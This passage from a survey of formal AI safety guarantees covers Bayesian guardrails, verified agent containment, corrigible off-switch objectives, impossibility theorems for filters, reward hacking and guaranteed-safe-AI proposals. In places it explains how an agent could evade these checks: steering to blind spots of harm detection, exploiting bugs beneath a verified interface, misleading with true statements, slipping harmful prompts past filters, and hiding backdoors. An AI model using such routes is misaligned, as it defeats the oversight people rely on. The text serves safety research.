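*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tries to limit the risk of an action when several models of the world, which it calls theories, fit the evidence. The system gives each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive, so theories that predicted the data well gain probability. Each theory also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, and a guardrail can reject the action if the risk is too high.

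The difficulty is deciding which theory's prediction to use. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people who disagree, one of whom is right. If they vote, that person may be outvoted. The true risk cannot be higher than the most pessimistic estimate, but if the committee always accepts that estimate, one implausible theory could block almost everything. The researchers therefore multiply each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, and use the harm predicted by the theory with the largest product as the bound.

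Here is a made-up example with three theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 1% | 0.0090 |
| B | 0.099 | 10% | 0.0099 |
| C | 0.001 | 90% | 0.0009 |

Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 10%. The bound holds if A or B is true, but if C is true, the real risk is 90%.

The theorem shows that such errors eventually stop: with probability 1, the bound always holds after some number of observations. This requires that the true theory is on the list with a probability above zero, that the list is finite or countably infinite, and that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution.

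Enough data of this kind will make the true theory the most probable one. Let w be its probability and h the harm it predicts, and let w′ and h′ be the same quantities for the selected theory. The selected theory has the largest product of probability and harm, so w·h ≤ w′·h′. Since w′ is no larger than w, the true risk h is at most the bound h′.

However, the theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, a weakness it shares with the asymptotic guarantees in cryptography. A guardrail that relies on the bound too soon may approve the action that would have shown theory C to be right.

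Independent samples are also unrealistic for an agent whose actions change what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove further bounds for non-independent data, but these hold only with some probability, and raising that probability generally loosens them.

Several practical problems remain open. Computing the exact probabilities of all theories is usually infeasible, so a real system would have to approximate them. It would also need a source of information about harm, which the researchers leave to future work. If the true theory is not on the list, the probabilities settle on the theories closest to it, which can match ordinary data very closely and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

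The paper also describes how an agent might get around the guardrail. If the part of the system that recognises harm fails in a few situations that are difficult to reach, an agent could steer towards one of them and do harm that the system does not record. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, in which the agent exploits a failure in harm detection.

### Software that makes no assumptions about the agent

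The theorem in *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) needs no theory of the world. It establishes a property of the agentic framework, the software that carries out an AI agent's requests. The agent's output reaches this software as a typed action, a request with a fixed form such as "read this file" or "use this tool", and the framework carries it out or refuses it.

The proof models the AI as a procedure with no code inside it, which may return any action of the permitted type. The verifier has to show that the framework obeys its policy whatever the procedure returns. The adversary is therefore the agent itself, with no limit on its intelligence or computing time, as in the proof for the ledger.

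The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple abstract model and a more detailed model of how the software operates. It has three steps:

1. Show that the abstract model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions.
2. Show that each step of the detailed model matches a step of the abstract model with the same action, in such a way that if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.
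3. Take any sequence of actions and match it step by step from the start. The abstract model obeys the policy throughout, so the detailed model does too.

Moon and Varshney checked the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They applied it to PocketFlow, a small framework, with an interface that offers four kinds of action. The verified policy lets the agent read files only in a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agentic framework.

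To apply the theorem to a running system, they assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface, an assumption they call effect exclusivity. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system, Python or the hardware, which could give the agent a way around the interface. It also does not cover the translation from Dafny to the Python program that runs, though the researchers tested that program on both permitted and forbidden actions.

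Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already covers every sequence of typed actions, but a more capable agent is more likely to break effect exclusivity by finding a bug beneath the interface. They mention a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly ten years, and they recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something gets past the framework.

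The guarantee does not cover deception. An agent can read a permitted file and lie about its contents. If the approved tools include one for sending email, the verified PocketFlow policy does not limit what the emails contain. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that almost no guarantee would remain if the framework let the agent run arbitrary commands. The guarantee therefore depends on a narrow interface, which restricts what the agent can do for its owner.

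Unlike a shield, the verified framework needs no model of how the environment responds. It can stop an agent from reading a forbidden file, but without such a model it cannot predict whether a permitted action will lead to trouble later.

The researchers used AI models to write the specifications and proofs. They normally hid the software from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that it could not simply describe what the software already did. In a comparison run without this barrier, the standard specification template did not fit one of the two test programs, and the model left a field blank. A rule about everything recorded in that field was then true only because nothing was ever recorded there. The specification still passed all three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. The false claim about 3ˣ = 5 had become provable in the same way.

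### An objective that puts the off-switch first

Shields and verified frameworks constrain an agent from outside. Another approach is to design an objective under which the agent's best strategy is to let people stop it. An agent that accepts correction and shutdown is called corrigible. Under a 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, does not prevent people from pressing its off-switch, does not try to get the switch pressed, and makes sure that any agents it creates behave the same way. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

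*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019), an early attempt to prove such behaviour, adds a safety layer to an agent that maximizes an objective. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", but warned that hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break it.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with a game that lasts one round. The agent has an action in mind and three options. It can disable the off-switch and act, it can wait for a person to approve the action or shut the agent down, or it can shut itself down. Neither the agent nor the person necessarily knows the full state of the world. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five scores, in descending order of weight:

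1. Deference is +1 if the agent waits for the person and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down.
2. Switch access is 0 if the agent leaves the switch as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 if anything is false.
4. Caution is 0 if the action leaves future options open, and falls as low as −1 if it does not.
5. The task score measures ordinary usefulness and lies between −B and B.

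Theorem 1 shows that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an agent following any optimal strategy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and leaves options open, and only then tries to do well at the task. For example, suppose the weights are 30, 25, 20, 10 and 1, and B is 1. Waiting instead of acting gains 60 points on deference. Acting cannot make up for this on switch access, because it disables the switch. It could gain at most 40 points on truthfulness, 10 on caution and 2 on the task, or 52 in total. Since this is less than 60, the agent waits, however attractive the action is.

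The theorem resolves some of the difficulties with off-switches that Arbital described. An agent that waits because waiting itself scores highly has no reason to disable the switch, and it cannot gain by lying to the person who controls it. But truthfulness here means only that each statement is true, so an agent could still mislead the person with true statements. The person may also make a bad decision. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good, or be beneficial without being corrigible. For this design, the paper shows that people benefit on average if they always press the switch when their information suggests the action will make things worse.

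The guarantee covers only agents that pursue this objective, not every strategy. Nayebi also considers an agent that has learned the five scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly. In a single round, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most a constant times the total error. The constant shrinks as the safety margins (such as the 8 points between 60 and 52) grow. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem assumes that the error is small in every possible history. Tests can estimate an average, but an optimizer is likely to seek out the histories where the learned score is too high.

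### From one round to many

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but the bound becomes very weak. The extended theorem uses a discount factor γ, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

2Sγ/(1 − γ),

where S is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth. One of the three margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while S is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are larger. A little algebra then shows that γ must be below 1/9. The theorem as stated therefore covers only agents that care less than one-ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but this does not help with the condition, because larger weights also increase S.

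The bound on the probability of failure grows with the number of rounds T by a factor of

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

With γ = 1/9 and ten rounds, this is more than 400 million, and smaller values of γ make it larger still. The bound is therefore informative only if the errors are extraordinarily small. A separate bound covers the gradual loss of human control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if none of the failures above occurs, this bound allows up to a 99.6% chance that the loss passes 0.9 within 100 rounds.

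The result for one round is much stronger than the result for many rounds, and useful agents take many steps. But none of this shows that the agent would misbehave over many rounds, since someone may find a tighter proof.

Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules after an attacker has altered it. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program stops. A checker that worked in every case could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible.

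This obstacle disappears if the check covers only a fixed number of steps, H. Nayebi states that an efficient randomized procedure can then decide whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The procedure could also reveal whether the agent is safe without revealing its code or its users' data.

The claim about efficiency seems too strong if read literally. An agent could guess a random solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. The probability of a violation would then be zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An efficient way to decide, for any agent, whether this probability is zero would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Running the agent many times can support a weaker claim, that the probability of a violation within H steps is below some limit.

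### What each guarantee costs

All five approaches make an agent less useful in some way.

| Approach | Strategies covered | Main assumptions | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | Random choice from the top fraction q of a base distribution | The base distribution rarely causes harm, and harm does not come from combinations of separately chosen actions | The agent rarely does anything the trusted source would almost never do |
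| Shield | Every strategy | The real environment stays within the model | A vague model blocks harmless actions |
| Bayesian bound | Any action that the guardrail evaluates | The true theory is on the list, and there are enough data | Wrong but plausible theories block harmless actions |
| Containment verification | Every sequence of typed actions | Every effect passes through the verified interface | The agent can use only a narrow set of actions |
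| Corrigible objective | Optimal or nearly optimal strategies for one objective | The agent pursues that objective, and its learned scores are accurate in every history | A person must approve each action |

Safety restrictions are easiest to accept when the task is already narrow. A water tank controller is almost as useful with a shield that keeps the level below a certain mark, but a general assistant is much less useful if it can only use four kinds of action or has to wait for approval at every step.

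The table also shows a trade-off between the strategies a theorem covers and the harms it can address. Shields and verified frameworks cover any agent, but someone has to define the violation in terms of a model or an interface. A quantilizer's bound covers harms that nobody has described, but only if the agent chooses its actions by quantilizing.

In the earlier example of the purchasing agent, a quantilizer would sign the contract for 500 units at most 1/q times as often as a human buyer would. A shield would block it if the model included debts, and a Bayesian guardrail would block it if enough of the evidence had come from contracts that went wrong. A verified framework could leave out any action for signing contracts, but the agent might still be able to agree to one using an approved email tool. Under Nayebi's objective, the agent would show the contract to its owner and wait, and the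 owner would have to notice that it was for 500 units.

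## Which guarantees have been proved impossible?

Several proofs show that certain guarantees cannot exist. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every agent, whether that agent will ever break the rules. Other proofs concern the rewards people give an optimizer and the filters they put around a language model. Each proof rules out one exact statement, but announcements of these results often make them sound much broader.

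### No checker is right about every program

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues imagined a guard that examines a program and its input before anyone runs it, blocks the program if running it would harm people, and allows it otherwise. They proved that no guard can do this correctly for every program and input.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure solves it for every program. Suppose that some procedure H did. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary that reads the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. Contrary then runs forever if H's result is "stops", and stops if H's result is "runs forever". When Contrary receives its own code, either result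 is wrong, so H does not solve the problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect guard would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I, where T only computes and cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the guard whether the new program is harmful.

The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a correct answer from the guard would reveal whether T stops. No procedure can determine this for every T and I, so no guard can be right about every program. Nayebi's proof about agents uses the same construction, and neither proof relies on a hardness assumption.

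This limit applies to more than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, which anyone can check by running it for 1,000 steps.

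### Why the spending cap escapes the theorem

The paper's press release was headlined *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society). *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Programmers can also write code to be easier to verify, as the makers of seL4 did.

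The busy beaver problem, an example from the original paper, supports this reply. It asks which Turing machine with a given number of states writes the most symbols before it stops. A Turing machine is a simple computer that moves along a tape, writing symbols according to a short table of rules. No single method solves the problem for every number of states. As of 2021, the five-state record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that any of about 40 other machines would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining five-state machines with a proof verified with the proof checker Coq. People can therefore solve the cases they care about even when a problem is unsolvable in general, although the methods have to become more complex without limit as the machines grow.

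Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They also argue that formal verification works only for classes of programs too restricted to be useful here. This is a serious point, because if one particular program can run every other program, no procedure can predict what it will do on every input. CSER answers that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs, and that useful tasks do not require it to. That answer has become less convincing, since today's agents constantly write and run new code.

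A better answer is that the paper also assumes the machine has some operation available that harms people, and the ledger with the spending cap removes such an operation. The agent behind the ledger may run any program, and no procedure can predict for every agent whether it will ever request more than the cap allows. The ledger doesn't need that prediction, because it compares the amount requested with the cap each time a request arrives.

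The guard in the theorem also has to allow every harmless program. A more cautious guard could allow only programs that come with a computer-checked proof of safety. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never allow a program that violates the specification. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly conclude that any practical method must accept some rate of error, but a designer can ensure that all the errors are unnecessary refusals.

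### Gödel and guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) makes a related argument about guardrails for language models, using Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. In June 2026 NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The published proof establishes a different result, based on Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the text x is longer than n bits". For a large n, this is true of infinitely many texts, but no reliable checker can confirm it for even one. If a checker could, a short program could search through all texts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, then output that text x. The program must contain the number n, but storing an n of one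 million takes only about 20 bits. The program would therefore output x while being much shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement the checker confirmed.

Vassilev applies this to prompts that a policy forbids. But the statement nobody can confirm is about how far a prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail only has to decide whether the prompt is acceptable. The proof even takes its prompt x from those the policy already blocks. A finite guardrail that accepts only ten approved, harmless questions is also a simple counterexample to the broader claim, because no adversarial prompt gets past it. Such a guardrail is nearly useless, so a convincing impossibility theorem has to require that the guardrail also accept a wide range of ordinary prompts.

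NIST's practical advice, which does not depend on the theorem, is that developers should keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### When is it safe to optimize a stand-in?

Developers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they give an optimizer a proxy reward that stands in for the true one. Optimizing a proxy can go wrong. For example, a program that steered a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of following the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when this can never happen. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one strategy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of strategies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a strategy with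 a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives the robot 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, it has eight strategies, and the two rewards are unhackable. Switching to a strategy with a higher proxy reward gains the owner at least 1 from the attic and bedroom and loses at most 1 from the kitchen, so the owner's total never falls.

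A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms. Small changes in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

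Now let the robot choose at random, and return to the proxy that counts the attic and bedroom:

| Strategy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house with probability 5/12, otherwise nothing | 1.25 | 0.83 |

The proxy favors the first strategy and the owner favors the second, so the rewards have become hackable.

The number 5/12 comes from the general proof. Suppose that two rewards are unhackable and that neither gives every strategy the same score.

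1. Some strategy is best by both rewards, and some strategy is worst by both. Otherwise the rewards would already disagree about a pair. Here the best is to clean everything and the worst is to clean nothing.
2. Using the best strategy with some probability, and the worst one otherwise, can produce any score in between. Every strategy therefore matches one such mixture by the true reward and one by the proxy. Cleaning only the attic matches a probability of 1/3 by the true reward (1 out of 3) and 1/2 by the proxy (1 out of 2).
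3. If the two probabilities differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the strategy by one reward and lower by the other, so the rewards are hackable after all. Halfway between 1/3 and 1/2 is 5/12.
4. The two probabilities must therefore be equal for every strategy, which means that both rewards rank all strategies in the same order.

This argument relies on strategies that toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for strategies that depend only on the current state, in any environment with finitely many states and actions. When all random strategies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores all strategies equally. This remains true if we consider only strategies with close to the maximum proxy score, or only those that are almost free of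 randomness. But if the agent is restricted to a finite set of strategies, at least two of which behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that neither scores all the strategies equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

The theorem shows that a harmful step exists, not that an optimizer will take it. A robot that fully optimizes the proxy in the table will clean both the attic and the bedroom, which is worth at least 2 to the owner, more than either strategy listed. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if the robot could please its owner more by solving climate change than by washing dishes, although training would almost never lead it there. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", so their statement that learned rewards "cannot be safely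 optimized" seems too strong, but it is fair to say that nobody can guarantee safety merely by choosing a good proxy. They recommend restricting the available strategies, limiting how hard the agent optimizes, or using other methods, including quantilizers.

### Filters that are faster than the model

Many developers use a smaller model as a filter, which reads each prompt before the main model does or each answer before the user does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether such filters can work without access to the inside of the main model. Goldwasser is one of the researchers. They published a revised version at ICLR, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026). Informally, their theorem about prompts is:

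For every varied source of ordinary prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the ordinary ones.

The theorem shows that at least one model defeats every fast filter, but it does not show that every model does. A developer may still be able to build a filter for a particular model.

The proof uses a cryptographer's security game with the roles reversed. The filter is the adversary, which has to tell two kinds of message apart, and the attacker benefits from the guarantee. The theorem therefore covers every filter at once, under several conditions:

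1. **Assumption.** Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes a set amount of time, even with many processors working in parallel.
2. **Speed.** If the model can run for t steps, the theorem typically covers filters limited to about t^ε steps in sequence, for some ε between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/2 and a model that runs for a trillion steps, the filter gets a million. A filter that is only twice as fast as the model may fall outside the theorem.
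3. **Access.** The filter's developers may try out prompts on the model during training, but the filter cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) when it is in use.
4. **Usefulness.** The filter must accept ordinary prompts with high probability, and there must be many different ones. This excludes the guardrail with ten approved questions.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result that cover any filter running in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. These versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key.

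The researchers admit that the models in their proof behave in a "contrived and deliberately pathological manner". But they argue that a filter an outside body imposes on all models has to work for all of them, so one bad model is enough to show that it doesn't. They add that cryptographic flaws that looked artificial have later caused real losses, as when a thief took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

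The first defence is stronger because the theorem rules out a low-compute filter guaranteed to work for whatever model a company attaches to it. The precedent from cryptography shows only that contrived flaws sometimes turn out to matter. With random oracles, 27 years passed between the first contrived failures and a comparable one in a widely used protocol. Quanta Magazine's headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) leaves out both the restriction to some models and the limit on the filter's speed.

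### Harm that nobody can recognize in time

A filter that reads answers has more information than one that reads only prompts. Even so, Ball and colleagues prove that for every model M, there exist another model M′, about as fast as M, and a measure of harm such that M′ can give answers that are harmful by that measure but that no efficient filter can distinguish from M's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

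The measure represents what happens after somebody acts on an answer. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it, and it may take far longer to compute than either can run. In the researchers' example, an AI system writes a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

To prove the theorem, Ball and colleagues choose the measure of harm together with the model, rather than starting with a harm that people already care about and showing that nobody can detect it. They acknowledge that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognize, so the theorem does not apply to filters for a leaked password or a payment above the cap.

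Villa and colleagues analyze this theorem in their own formalism, where the function φ serves as the harm measure. They point out that the new model and the new measure in effect communicate through a channel that the filter cannot detect. Such a channel requires a task that is hard for the filter but not for the measure. They also argue that the new model violates their completeness requirement that a system must usually give acceptable results when nobody attacks it.

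They are right that the situation is unusual, but their objection does not remove the problem. The owner hopes the model is complete but cannot easily confirm it, since no program can compute φ, and an incomplete model is the kind that needs a filter.

### Can judgment come from outside?

Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make an AI system safe, and that the system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment". They want auditors to have access to models' weights and argue that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

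These conclusions go further than the theorems. The ledger is outside the agent but still enforces the cap, because overspending is easy to recognize. The theorems also do not show that access to the weights would be enough. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, in some networks, a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* introduces the subject for general readers.

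Ball and colleagues use their results to criticize a proposal by some of the researchers behind the Bayesian guardrail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals and take no actions. It could check the actions of a more dangerous agent and block those that are too risky.

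Ball and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI weaker than the agent cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the system it oversees, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent at all. Bengio and colleagues also propose a second, more powerful Scientist AI to check experiments that the first one suggests. Ball and colleagues answer that even a stronger checker may miss some dangers, and that a trustworthy first system should not need one. They think some actions can be judged only by carrying them out, so a system without agency cannot always judge harm.

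The question about the untrusted agent is a good one, but the argument against a second checker treats trust as all or nothing. Suppose one in 100 of the first system's suggestions is a dangerous experiment, and the second system misses one dangerous experiment in 100. If their errors are independent, only one suggestion in 10,000 is a dangerous experiment that gets through. The theorem describes a case where the errors are not independent, because the first system's harmful answers are exactly the ones the second cannot recognize. Whether real systems would fail together like this is an empirical question.

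The two groups also disagree less about guarantees than they appear to. Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed to determine whether their guardrail would guarantee "absolute safety", especially if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to require constraints on the design of the agent itself.

### How cryptographers used impossibility proofs

Impossibility proofs have often shown cryptographers which part of a definition to change. Shannon's proof about key length did not rule out short keys once Goldwasser and Micali limited the adversary's computing power. Canetti and Fischlin's proof about commitments showed that the two parties needed outside help, such as a shared random string.

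The counterexamples in research on scrambling programs were as contrived as the models of Ball and colleagues. Cryptographers at first wanted a scrambled program to reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method achieves this for every program, using programs designed to give away a secret to anyone who has their code. They also suggested a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell their scrambled versions apart. At first it was unclear whether this would be useful, but from 2013 cryptographers found many applications for it. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve it under assumptions much better studied than those about multilinear maps.

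Research on proxy rewards has begun to develop in the same way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition for unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and proposes another definition of hacking. The definition starts from a reference strategy that people already use, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that strategy leads to. Hacking occurs when the strategy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference strategy.

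This definition allows positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the conditions of its main theorem, a proxy corrected with feedback is not hackable by this definition. The guarantee is weaker than unhackability in two ways. It only ensures performance at least as good as the reference strategy's, which may be poor. It also applies only to the strategy that scores best on the proxy, which real training may never reach, and it allows the true reward to fall along the way.

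No replacement definition for filters has become standard yet, but the theorems' conditions suggest possible changes. A new definition could allow the filter as much computing time as the model, give it access to the model's weights, or cover only models that developers have trained in a specified way. The theorem about answers suggests limiting the guarantee to harms that a computer can recognize before anyone acts on the answer.

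## Can a guarantee reach beyond the computer into the world?

Much of the harm people worry about happens outside the computer, like the debt to the supplier that the proof about the ledger leaves out. Since 2023, several well-known AI researchers have proposed modeling the outside world mathematically, so that a theorem covers an AI system's effects on the world as well as what its code does. A rule for driverless cars is a practical example, although it proves less than one might expect.

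### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that dangerous machines run only actions that come with a proof of safety. An untrusted AI system could write the proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code would reject any false ones.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" proposes the provable contract as its main building block. This is a piece of secure hardware that carries out an action only after checking that it meets a formal specification. Such contracts could control drones, DNA synthesizers and the chips that run AI. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software, the data center, the synthesizer and the drones would not work without a proof of safety for each.

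Tegmark and Omohundro take cryptography as their model. They want precise descriptions of the hardware, of what an adversary can do and of which outcomes are unacceptable, much as in a security game. Ideally, the device that checks proofs would be provably safe against "specified levels of attack". They accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, so they want one that detects tampering and erases its secret keys before anyone can misuse the device. They would like a proof that its sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research.

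The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above human level. The argument is based on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which anything true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable AI system may find it.

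If a single computer is safe, that can be proved in principle, because someone with unlimited time could check every state. But the proof may be too long for anyone to find, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. Outside the computer, the axioms have to describe the world, and a proof is only as reliable as that description.

### Three parts, each with its own scale

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a guarantee would need. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio. They divide the problem into three parts:

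- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. For the purchasing agent, it would have to predict which emails create a debt.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example that the owner never owes or pays more than 100 units in total.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

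The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where possible, the model should include too much rather than too little.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales have different lengths, so the same number means different things for different parts.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
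|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | Plain language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Tests under randomized conditions |
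| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognize some concepts | Automated search for failures, from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also looks at internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
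| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Levels 0 and 5 on the world-model scale both involve no world model. At level 0 the developer leaves the assumptions about the world unstated, while at level 5 the theorem holds without any. The spending cap comes close to level 5, since its proof assumes only that the ledger's processor and memory work, and nothing about the agent or the suppliers. It also has a level 3 specification and a level 10 verifier. It rates this highly because it covers only payments.

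Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough, but a strong verifier can't make up for a weak model. The levels can also vary within one system, and the researchers expect much more rigour to be possible for sensors than for human society.

### How far behind should a driverless car stay?

Driving is a good test because a collision is much easier to define than harm in general. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at the driving technology company Mobileye.

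The researchers wanted a proof because road tests would take too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers assumed the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Confirming a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and they would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

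The simplest rule concerns a car that follows another along a single lane. It has to keep far enough back to stop in time if the car in front suddenly brakes. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate, at a rate of at most a. Afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B, which is larger than b.

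Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), ρ is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 meters per second squared.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers at most 20 + 1 = 21 meters and reaches 22 meters per second.
2. It then needs at most 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 meters to stop.
3. The front car travels at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters before it stops.
4. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

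Comparing the stopping points is enough, because the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both stop.

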